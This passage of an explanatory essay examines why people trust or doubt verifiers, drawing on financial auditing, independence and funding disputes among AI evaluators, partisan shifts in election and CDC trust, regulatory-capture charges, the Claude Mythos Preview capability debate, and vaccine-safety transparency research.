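Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law made a committee of independent directors, instead of the company's managers, responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. As of 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally altered the incentives of third-party auditors.

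Whether American audits are now good depends on how they are measured. In its 2023 inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits it reviewed, a rate its chair called "unacceptably high". Doxey, Mathews and colleagues argue in *The State of Audit Quality* that audits should instead be judged by whether the accounts turn out to be wrong. On that measure, audits look excellent. The share of annual accounts that later needed a major correction fell from about 8.5% in 2005 to below 5% by 2007 and 1–2% in recent years. Of the 4,412 audits inspectors found deficient between 2004 and 2021, only about 5% led to a correction of the company's accounts.

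These figures are consistent. A deficiency means the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence, and an unsupported opinion can still be correct. Inspectors also pick riskier audits, so the 46% does not describe audits in general.

The low correction rate doesn't measure how often wrong accounts get past the auditor, which is what a doubter wants to know (f in the earlier model). If 3% of companies would publish seriously wrong accounts when nobody checked them, an auditor who approved every set unread would be right 97% of the time. Doxey and colleagues consider a similar case and reply that such an auditor's record would suffer over time, but the correction rate still wouldn't measure f. Inspections come closer, because inspectors check whether the auditor did the work that would have caught an error.

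Corrections also include only the errors that somebody found and admitted. After Andersen collapsed, its clients came under much closer scrutiny, which gave a rare look at the rest. From what this scrutiny revealed, Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that 41% of companies had been materially misstating their accounts before the 2002 reforms, and that 10% had been committing securities fraud. When Cade, Gunn and Vandenberg later surveyed executives, none admitted directly to fraudulent accounts. Using a technique that concealed individual answers, the researchers estimated that 12.4% of firms had produced fraudulent accounts over five years, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%.

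Doxey and colleagues think widespread hidden misreporting is unlikely, since short sellers, journalists and incoming executives all have reasons to expose it. They are probably right that the 41% figure is no guide to today's rate. Still, PCAOB inspectors review the auditor's files but don't redo the company's accounts, so American auditing has no counterpart to Gujarat's re-checks. As a result, nobody can say with much confidence how many bad accounts pass. One of the paper's authors holds a professorship named after the audit firm Ernst & Young. The paper declares no competing interests and its evidence can be judged on its merits, but readers who already distrust audit firms will notice the connection.

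Doxey and colleagues distinguish independence in fact, which makes a verdict more accurate, from independence in appearance, which outsiders need to believe it. The people who choose auditors may not put appearance first. When 17 audit committee members compared hypothetical audit teams, a record of accurate opinions influenced them most. How well the team communicated with the committee and managers mattered almost as much, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Good communication helps auditors find errors, but it also helps them keep the job.

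### Who pays AI evaluators and what they may publish

Outside evaluations of AI usually happen because a developer agrees to them or commissions and pays for them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that the developer controls the terms either way. Some of them are affiliated with evaluation organizations and so have an interest in how this market develops, but Brundage and colleagues reached much the same conclusion.

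Some evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, and British taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute. Both still need developers to give them access. METR has also accepted free model access and usage credits, which are worth money and which a company can stop providing.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats reliance on a company's computers or models as itself a limit on an evaluator's independence. An evaluator that relies on them has a reason to avoid findings that might put future access at risk, even if nobody at the company asks it to. In the paper's study of twelve African evaluation projects, local teams that designed the tests but did not control the computing, data, funding and model access had at most partial independence. Public institutes can face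 the same problem. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote tasks for an international testing exercise in 2025, but Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no record shows that Kenya ran the models.

Contracts can also restrict what evaluators publish. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve it before publication, which METR said was not true of any other report on its website. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and the approval doesn't mean that OpenAI changed anything, but readers can't tell whether it did.

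In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business. Fuller access should improve the testing, but it may make the evaluators look less independent. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing the findings have already appeared. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that contracts could require evaluators to disclose financial and personal conflicts, as financial auditors must. It also warns that an assessment could lose credibility if the developer has too much control over the evaluators' notes and records.

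New state laws address parts of the problem. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risks. Developers will no longer choose whether to be audited, though they may still choose the auditor. A California law passed in September 2026 lets evaluators earn an official designation by demonstrating expertise and independence, but it doesn't require developers to use designated evaluators. A designation could raise L in the formula above if the state withdrew it from evaluators caught filing false reports, but Gujarat's regulator had the same power and it was not enough to prevent false reports.

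### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute in 2025 showed how hidden funding can damage trust in a result that may have been sound. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics on which earlier models had managed about 2%. The research group Epoch AI had built the benchmark with OpenAI's support, but did not disclose that support until the day of the announcement.

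In January, critics revealed that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch acknowledged that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of the o3 announcement. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Epoch had held back some problems for its own tests. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running an independent evaluation.

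The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had also changed, so the lower score is not evidence of cheating. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems.

Epoch apologized and promised more openness. If it had named its funder from the start, readers could have allowed for the conflict of interest and otherwise judged the benchmark on its merits. Instead they learned about the money from critics, which gave them a reason to doubt Epoch as well as OpenAI. The contract's secrecy probably did more harm than the funding, since Epoch could hardly have paid for hundreds of original research-level problems without a sponsor.

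### Does the public notice who did the audit?

A survey experiment with 3,002 people tested reactions to AI audits. It gave some respondents information about audits and asked people to choose between invented companies with varying features. Respondents preferred companies that had audits, but they valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. The study's conference abstract reports only the direction of these effects, so they may be small. Even an external audit might not persuade someone who thinks the whole industry is lying.

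The ranking fits other evidence. Brundage and colleagues cite research from several industries in which auditing made companies' claims more credible than self-reporting did. Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues report in *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?* that American voters care more about how an election audit is conducted, including who conducts it, than about what it finds. For AI, some of the distrust of self-audits may have little to do with money. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) attributes their poor credibility partly to the fact that companies use different methods and rarely show outsiders the results.

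It is less clear which outsider people want. Brundage and colleagues cite a poll in which Americans preferred independent experts to direct government testing, but respondents in the Verasight survey described earlier trusted the government over Anthropic by about two to one. The results probably differ because the two polls compared the government with different alternatives. "Independent experts" is also a flattering description, and people might feel differently about a named firm that the developer had picked and paid.

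In the RAND survey, Sargent and colleagues found that people who cared more about monitoring AI were more likely to trust a multinational partnership to run advanced systems and less likely to trust private firms. The question was about running AI rather than auditing it, so the evidence is limited, but the people who care most about oversight seem to be among the hardest for a private evaluator to persuade.

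### Public or private evaluators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic comparison of public and private auditing. It examines nine established auditing regimes and finds no single best arrangement. The right division of work depends on how dangerous the product is, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to check the company's claims. Because AI scores high on all three, the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could audit companies' governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access, with a public body supervising them.

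This division makes sense for trust as well as for safety. A government evaluator does not need the developer's business, so V in the formula is close to zero, and a government can give itself a legal right to the access that a private firm has to negotiate. Private evaluators would do the kinds of work that other industries already know how to audit. Supervisors could re-check a random sample of that work, as in Gujarat, and paying private evaluators from a common fund, as some have proposed, would weaken their ties to particular clients.

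Public bodies have conflicts of interest too. A government may want its country's AI companies to succeed, or may be one of their largest customers, and officials may hope to work for the companies later. Governments also need enough staff to use their powers. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union could need hundreds of employees for AI audits, comparable to the staff of its nuclear safety and life sciences regulators. With fewer, a public evaluator would have to rely on the developer's own tests and explanations, and skeptics could fairly ask how much it had checked itself.

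## Political loyalty and the word of leaders

A public evaluator works for a government that voters can replace. After a change of government, people who trusted the evaluator's verdicts may start to doubt them, and people who doubted them may start to trust them, even if the evaluator works exactly as before. The best measurements of this effect come from American elections, where researchers have interviewed the same voters before and after the winner changed.

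### Confidence that follows the winner

Clinton (2025), in *Contingent Confidence*, surveyed more than 54,000 registered voters around the 2024 presidential election, including about 2,000 a day just before and after Election Day. Respondents rated how likely it was that the national vote count was accurate, and Clinton counted "very likely" and "extremely likely" as confidence. As soon as the television networks projected Donald Trump's victory, Republican confidence rose by 31 percentage points, or 123%, which implies a jump from about 25% to 56%. Democratic confidence fell by 12 points, from about 75% to 63%.

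Clinton interviewed 6,000 of these voters in both October and December, so the shift is not due to different people answering. Confidence had risen among 37.5% of the Republicans and fallen among 17.5% of the Democrats. Election procedures did not change between the interviews. Voters' opinions of their own state's count also changed in much the same way, although states run elections differently.

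Good Authority's *Many Trump supporters now think U.S. elections are fair* (2025) reports the same pattern in a second panel, which followed 6,175 adults from 2020 to 2024. The share of Trump supporters who agreed that American elections are fair rose from 28% before the 2024 election to 55% after it, while agreement among Kamala Harris's supporters fell from 82% to 74%. Even after Trump won, only 11% of his supporters strongly agreed.

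Voters with the strongest feelings for one party and against the other changed their minds most, though the effect was modest. Clinton takes this as a sign of motivated reasoning. But the earlier probability model can produce a similar swing without any bias, because anyone who suspects one side of cheating can treat the result as evidence about the count. Suppose a Republican thinks there is a 25% chance that the count is honest and a 75% chance that Democrats will rig it. This voter gives Trump a 50% chance of winning an honest count and a 12.5% chance of winning a rigged one. A Trump victory should then raise the voter's confidence in the count to about 57%, and a defeat should lower it to about 16%.

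Beliefs about the previous election are harder to explain this way. Reuters (2026) reported in April that 63% of Republicans still believed Trump's false claim that the 2020 election was stolen, a share that had barely changed in recent years. If the 2024 result had persuaded Republicans that the system was sound, some of them should have reconsidered 2020. But the belief can survive almost any result, because those who hold it can say that Republican vigilance prevented fraud in 2024 or that Trump's lead was too large for fraud to overcome. The party's campaigners had supplied the second explanation before the election with the slogan "Too Big to Rig".

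### What a leader's accusation does

Voters heard from their leaders at the same time as they learned who had won, and Clinton says the surveys cannot separate the effect of leaders' words from the effect of the result. Harris conceded promptly in 2024, while Trump spent the weeks after the 2020 election claiming fraud. Twice as many Democrats were confident in the count after losing in 2024 as Republicans after losing in 2020. This suggests that leaders can limit or deepen the damage to voters' confidence, but the comparison involves different parties in different elections.

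*The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, by Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues, gives cleaner evidence from an experiment. After the 2018 midterm elections, the researchers randomly assigned 4,283 Americans to read different sets of tweets. One group read about non-political subjects. Two other groups read four or eight real tweets in which Trump and other prominent Republicans alleged fraud without evidence. A fourth group read four of these allegations followed by four fact-checks from the Associated Press, PBS NewsHour and the *New York Times*. Everyone then answered seven questions about the election, and the researchers combined the answers into one measure of confidence.

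Four tweeted allegations lowered confidence by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the middle of the sample to about the 44th percentile. Eight lowered it by 0.17, which is not measurably more. Among Republicans, eight allegations lowered confidence by 0.27 standard deviations, while Democrats showed no significant drop. Support for democracy itself did not measurably decline in any group.

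The fact-checks did little to repair the harm. People who read them after the allegations were still 0.09 standard deviations below the comparison group, and the researchers could not distinguish this small recovery from chance. Among Republicans, the fact-checks made almost no difference, with a drop of 0.18 whether or not people read them. The fact-checks did help on some individual questions, such as whether all eligible citizens had been able to vote.

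This does not show that corrections are useless. All three news organizations were mainstream outlets, and Berlinski and colleagues suggest that conservative media or Republican officials might have had more success with Republican readers. The researchers also measured opinions immediately, so the effects of the allegations or the corrections might have faded later. But a verifier who relies on journalists to answer a politician's accusation should expect the accusation to keep some of its effect, especially among that politician's supporters.

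### Arizona's partisan review

If people believe verifiers from their own side, a review by the doubters' allies should settle a dispute that official checks could not. Republicans in Arizona tried this in 2021. After Joe Biden won the state by 10,457 votes, the Republican majority in the state Senate used subpoenas to obtain the ballots and voting machines of Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix. The Senate hired Cyber Ninjas, a Florida security company that had never audited an election. Its chief executive had shared claims that fraud had cost Trump the election. The Senate paid $150,000 toward the review, and groups led by Trump's allies contributed more than $5 million.

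The reviewers spent months examining about 2.1 million ballots. They even inspected the paper for bamboo fibers because of a theory that someone had flown in fake ballots from Asia. In September they reported that their hand count gave Biden 99 more votes than the official result and Trump 261 fewer.

A Republican who had trusted the reviewers should have found their count very persuasive, because it did not show a Trump victory even though the reviewers had every incentive to find one.

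But the reviewers' report also listed tens of thousands of ballots as questionable. These included 23,344 mail ballots from people who might have moved, although voters can move temporarily or within the county and still vote legally. Trump said the review had found undeniable evidence of fraud. County officials, most of them Republicans, published a detailed rebuttal, and the state attorney general's investigators later found no support for the main allegations.

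People who already accepted Biden's victory therefore cited the review's count, while those who did not accept it cited the list of suspicious ballots. The persistent 63% in the Reuters poll is a national figure and cannot isolate the effect of one review in one state, but it gives no sign that many people changed their minds. The sponsors could make the reviewers more credible to doubters, but they could also tell those doubters which findings to believe. The review was also a poor check by technical standards, so neutral readers had little reason to rely on it as evidence for or against Biden's victory.

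### Trust in the CDC after a change of leadership

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends which vaccines children should have. Democrats' trust in its advice fell much further than their confidence in the vote count had. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) surveyed 2,205 adults in March and early April. The share who trusted the CDC's health recommendations had fallen from 77% to 50% in a year. Among Democrats it had fallen from 92% to 34%, while among Republicans it had risen from 63% to 67%.

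Party loyalty is an obvious explanation, since Trump's second administration had taken over the CDC. But the CDC itself had also changed, unlike the election procedures in Clinton's study. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, had dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. In January 2026 the CDC announced changes to the childhood vaccine schedule that, together with earlier ones, cut the number of diseases it covers for all children from 17 to 11.

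A Democrat who had trusted the old staff and methods could reasonably trust the new ones less. But in the Harvard poll, 68% of all adults agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced federal health recommendations too much, a larger share than Democrats alone could account for. Trust also fell from 80% to 66% in state health departments, which have different leaders. A change of policy at the CDC does not directly justify that drop.

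Another poll casts doubt on whether the parties swapped places. KFF (2026), a health research organization, asked 1,426 adults in January whether they trusted the CDC for reliable information about vaccines. Democrats were still ahead, by 55% to 43%, although their trust had fallen from 88% in September 2023. The two polls asked different questions, and Republicans may trust the agency's advice on food or exercise more than its advice on vaccines. Both polls found a steep fall in trust among Democrats, but whether Republicans now trust the agency more than Democrats do depends on how the question is worded.

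### Winning doubters by concession

Kennedy predicted that the shorter schedule would "rebuild trust in public health". KFF asked people who had heard at least something about the change, roughly half of all adults, how it had affected their trust in federal health agencies. Of these, 53% said the change had lowered their trust and 14% said it had raised it. Among Democrats, 80% reported less trust, while about half of Republicans reported no effect.

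The change did not clearly raise trust in the agencies among supporters of Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement, the people most likely to welcome it, either. Of these supporters, 28% trusted the agencies more and 27% trusted them less.

Both audiences can have good reasons to be unpersuaded by a concession of this kind. People who trusted the old schedule see the agency abandon it under political pressure, while those who distrusted it learn that the agency now considers years of its own advice excessive, and can expect the next administration to reverse the change. Both groups have reason to think that the advice depends on who is in power, which makes any future verdict seem less reliable.

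This is one case, and the polling took place within weeks of the announcement. People who tell a pollster that a policy reduced their trust may partly be expressing dislike of the policy. Trust among the former doubters might also grow slowly, though later evidence gives little sign of it. In a poll that Fortune (2026) reported in September, about six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike had little or no trust in the federal government on vaccine recommendations and safety. Vaccines were the only subject in that survey without a substantial partisan divide.

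The case is an argument against changing a conclusion to please doubters, but not against changing how a verifier works. For instance, an AI evaluator could let critics propose tests and still report whatever the tests showed.

### How far AI safety is a partisan subject

In the spring of 2026, opinion about AI was much less partisan than opinion about elections or vaccines. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

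On September 14, after AI company leaders had called for restraint, Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax" and accused Democrats of stirring up panic. Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump grouped these fears with climate change and the investigation of his ties to Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Polls later that month show a wider partisan gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans in an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast.

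| Question | Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, late September | About 75% | About 50% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% |
| Independent bodies should have to review the most powerful models | Verasight, June | 91% | 87% |
| Government should be able to block a risky model | Verasight, June | 83% | 80% |
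| The US government should have the final say in safety disputes | Verasight, June | 53% | 52% |

In the first two rows, Republican concern fell while Democratic concern barely moved, which fits the idea that Republicans followed their leader. This is not proof, because the pollsters and question wording differ and the companies' own warnings had dominated the news that month. Priorities may also explain part of the gap. Republicans put more weight on competing with China, and Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, notes that many Trump voters wanted to keep America's lead while recognizing serious risks. Such voters might consider AI dangerous and still not want to slow it down.

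One survey, by Verasight, tested a political cue by random assignment. It asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Among Republicans, 59% supported the proposal when no sponsor was named, and 48% supported it when the question credited it to Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent. Each version went to only part of the sample, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The question also concerned ownership rather than safety, but the result suggests that a well-known advocate can somewhat reduce support for an AI policy among the advocate's political opponents.

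Party loyalty explains less about whom Americans trusted in the US government's dispute with Anthropic over the safety of a new model. Verasight reports that far more Republicans trusted the government than the company, as loyalty to Trump would predict. Democrats also trusted the government more, although party loyalty should have pushed them towards Anthropic. Even so, a Pew Research Center study, which the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* summarizes, found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and that more Democrats than Republicans were skeptical.

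Neither party has established itself as the one voters trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on the issue, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would handle it better. A New York Times/Siena poll found a small advantage for Republicans (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Republican politicians are also divided. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously (Raw Story, 2026, *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk*).

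Supporters of both parties still want outside review, published test results and a government power to block dangerous models. About eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, consider it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people can agree on a rule and disagree about how it applies to a case. UMass Amherst's *Nearly All Americans Believe There is Corruption in the Federal Government* (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on what counts as corruption but judged the same conduct by a president differently depending on their party loyalty. A law requiring AI evaluations could therefore pass with support from both parties, but their supporters could still divide over the first politically awkward result.

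### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics doubt companies' warnings that their own products are dangerous because they think the companies stand to gain from regulation. Such warnings should otherwise be more credible, since they seem to go against the companies' interest. The critics' charge is "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Vice President JD Vance had also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump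 administration's AI doomer moment*.

The suspicion has some basis in economics. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, whereas start-ups and open-source developers would struggle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in reply to the charge in August that much depends on what a regulation contains, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026).

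Amodei's reply suggests judging such warnings by what the proposed rule would cost the company that supports it. A testing requirement that applies only to the largest developers would be expensive for Anthropic and cost a start-up nothing, while a license that every developer must buy would favor established firms. Anthropic's support for the testing requirement would therefore be better evidence of sincerity than its support for the license.

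Sacks demanded a harder test in September, when he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and ask for nothing in return, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. A company that did this would show that it meant its warnings, but one that refused might still be sincere, because it might fear that less careful rivals would overtake it.

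Trump has used the cost of regulation in the opposite way, asking why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies. One critic distrusts the warnings because regulation would help the companies, and another because it would hurt them. Someone who holds both views could not accept any proposal as honest. A company's motive determines only how much weight to give its word, so a self-interested warning can still be true.

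### Claude Mythos Preview, a doubted claim of danger

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. It withheld the model from general release, and officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risk. A month later, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that many security specialists were calmer and that some thought the response overblown. Their doubts had no obvious connection to political party.

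The doubters had a good argument, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several hacking benchmarks and its release had caused no catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI explained why the benchmark comparison was misleading. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and several of the benchmarks were so easy for both models that neither could score much higher.

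Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, into an index. It put the April version about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure whether a model can exploit a flaw to break into a system. On that ability, Anthropic's warning was justified. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had also reported a clear advance, especially in simulated attacks with many steps.

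The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a search on that scale might have uncovered many of the same flaws with older models. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better at finding problems than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

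Epoch AI separated the two abilities and listed the source of each score. Doubters could therefore accept one half of Anthropic's claim and keep questioning the other without first deciding whether they trusted the company. Some of the scores come from Anthropic's own tests, and a reader who distrusts the company can see which ones to leave out.

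## What happens when the evidence is published

Epoch AI's breakdown of the Mythos Preview scores suited readers willing to work through about fifteen benchmarks. Most people encounter published evidence as a total, a single story or a headline, and the form it takes can change what they conclude. Researchers have tested this in vaccine safety and election auditing, where officials routinely publish evidence of error and possible harm.

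### How the United States monitors vaccines in use

A vaccine trial rarely includes enough people to reveal a harm that affects one person in 100,000. US health agencies therefore keep looking for harms after a vaccine goes on sale, using some systems to collect reports of suspected harms and others to test whether the vaccine caused them.

The main system for collecting reports of suspected vaccine harm is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration set up in 1990. The Communication Initiative's *Can the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Be Used* explains that anyone can file a report for any reason and that the public can read the reports online. A report shows only that someone says a health problem followed a vaccination. The vaccine may have caused the problem, or the timing may be a coincidence. VAERS also misses many real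 cases and has no unvaccinated people for comparison, so nobody can use it alone to calculate how often a vaccine causes harm.

The CDC can test a suspicion with the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which connects the vaccination and medical records of millions of patients at large health care organizations. Researchers count how often a condition appears in the weeks after vaccination, then compare that with how often it appears in unvaccinated patients or in the same patients at other times. Doctors make these records whether or not anyone suspects the vaccine, so a frightening news story distorts them much less than it distorts VAERS.

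RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhea in babies, went on sale in 1998. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides inside another. Twelve of the babies had fallen ill within a week of a dose. These reports proved little by themselves. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses, and at the usual rate of roughly 50 cases per 100,000 infants a year, about 15 babies would have developed the condition in the week after a dose even if the vaccine were harmless. But VAERS usually receives reports of only a fraction of cases, so the 12 reports suggested that more babies had fallen ill in that week.

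Early figures from medical records in northern California and Minnesota also suggested a higher risk, but the numbers were too small to be conclusive. The CDC recommended suspending the vaccine that month, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Larger studies then confirmed the harm, at about one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants vaccinated.

The CDC had itself recommended RotaShield only months before it called for the vaccine's suspension. That should carry some weight with people who suspect the agency would hide bad news about a vaccine, though they can fairly reply that the CDC had different leaders in 1999.

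### Totals and individual reports

Opponents of vaccination often cite VAERS reports as proof of harm. In a 2016 study, Laura Scherer and colleagues tested whether openness about the system could reassure people. They surveyed 1,259 American adults about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. One group read only the CDC's standard two-page information sheet. A second group also read an explanation of VAERS and its totals for 2013, when people reported 24 disabilities and 7 deaths after about 10 million vaccinations. A third group read all of this and then the detailed report of each case.

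| What participants read | Would give the vaccine to a 12-year-old |
|---|---|
| Information sheet | 73% |
| Information sheet and VAERS totals | 78% |
| Information sheet, VAERS totals and individual reports | 61% |

Trust in the CDC followed the same pattern, rising slightly with the totals and falling with the individual reports. The gain from the totals is less certain. With about 420 people in each group, a five-point difference on this question could easily be due to chance, although Scherer and colleagues also found greater acceptance across their measures. The 17-point gap between the totals and the individual reports is far too large to be due to chance. Healio's *Access to detailed VAERS reports reduces vaccine acceptance* (2016) adds that people who read the reports saw more risk and less benefit in the vaccine than before the study, while both other groups saw less risk and more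 benefit.

Most readers of the reports did not see them as evidence of much harm. The most common answer, from 40.5%, was that the vaccine had caused none of the seven deaths, and only 2.2% thought it had caused all seven. Even someone who blamed the vaccine for two of the deaths would put the risk at one in five million.

Scherer and colleagues considered three explanations. People might have interpreted the reports to suit their existing views, but then the effect should have depended on those views, and it did not. The reports might have made the possible harms more vivid, which influenced even people who rejected the reports as evidence. Or the medical jargon might have left readers less sure of their decision. The experiment cannot distinguish between the last two explanations.

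The reports also left out the normal death rate, which readers needed for comparison. About 15 in every 100,000 American children aged 10 to 14 die each year from all causes. At that rate, more than 100 children would die within a month of ten million vaccinations from causes unrelated to the vaccine. Seven reported deaths are therefore no sign of danger by themselves, but hardly anyone reading about a dead child will think to do this calculation.

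### Admitting a vaccine's drawbacks

Health officials who know about a drawback can state it plainly or offer vague reassurance. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared the two. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, more than 13,000 people took part, half Danish and half American, and the researchers registered their plans in advance.

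Telling people openly about a vaccine's drawbacks made them less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance reduced trust and encouraged conspiracy beliefs without making people more willing to be vaccinated. Neither approach did much for people who had already lost trust. On this evidence, openness is better at keeping an audience's trust than at winning it back.

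Scherer's participants lost trust in the CDC after reading its evidence of possible harm, while Petersen's gained trust in authorities that admitted to drawbacks, but the two groups read very different material. Petersen's participants learned of a vaccine's drawbacks from someone who had already judged the evidence, whereas those in Scherer's third group had to judge 31 medical reports themselves. A reader who finds an unexplained death in a government database may wonder why the government has not explained it.

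The comparisons also differed. Petersen and colleagues compared openness with vagueness, whereas everyone in Scherer's study had already read a fairly open information sheet. Acceptance should depend on what people learn. Learning of a real drawback gives them a reason to want the vaccine less, however much they admire the honesty, while learning that ten million vaccinations led to only 31 reports of death or disability gives them a reason to want it more. This account fits both sets of results, but testing it would require an experiment that varied the drawbacks and the amount of raw detail separately.

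Two British experiments compared persuasive messages with balanced ones and examined how doubters responded. In the first (also summarized by The Communication Initiative), 2,928 adults read about COVID-19 vaccines in April 2021. The persuasive message was adapted from the National Health Service website, while the balanced one gave risks as well as benefits and described the quality of the evidence. The second experiment made the same comparison for nuclear power plants. Readers overall found the balanced message as trustworthy as the persuasive one in the vaccine experiment and more trustworthy in the nuclear one. Those who began with neutral or negative views found it more trustworthy in both. But the persuasive message about nuclear power produced more support for it, so communicators who want immediate agreement still have a reason to avoid balance.

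Being open about uncertainty can also protect trust later. In a December 2020 experiment with 2,165 people, Stedtnitz and colleagues told some participants the range of uncertainty around a hypothetical vaccine's safety and effectiveness. This did not make them doubt the figures or put them off the vaccine. When it then turned out worse than expected but still within the range, those who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine. An AI evaluator could expect a similar benefit from saying how much its tests might have missed, as long as any problems found later were no worse than it had allowed for.

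Doubters often blame poor communication. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Of this group, about 91% complained that the communication was incomprehensible, and about 61% felt that key information was missing. People are not always good judges of what changed their minds, and poor explanation is an easy reason to give. Still, many more of them complained about comprehension than about missing information, and releasing more raw data would address only the second complaint.

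### What voters want from an election audit

After the November 2022 elections, Jaffe and colleagues ran several experiments on election audits through the polling company YouGov, with a sample of 2,000 Americans. Their 2023 working draft distinguishes between telling people that an audit happened, what it found, and how officials carried it out.

In the first experiment, everyone read that a Democrat had won a recent presidential race. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that audits had taken place and that none had changed the outcome. The third and fourth groups read all of this, and also that an audit in one state had found a difference in the vote count, of 0.02% for the third group and 1% for the fourth. Everyone then rated their confidence that the candidate with the most votes had won, that the election was accurate and secure, and that officials had counted votes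 as voters intended.

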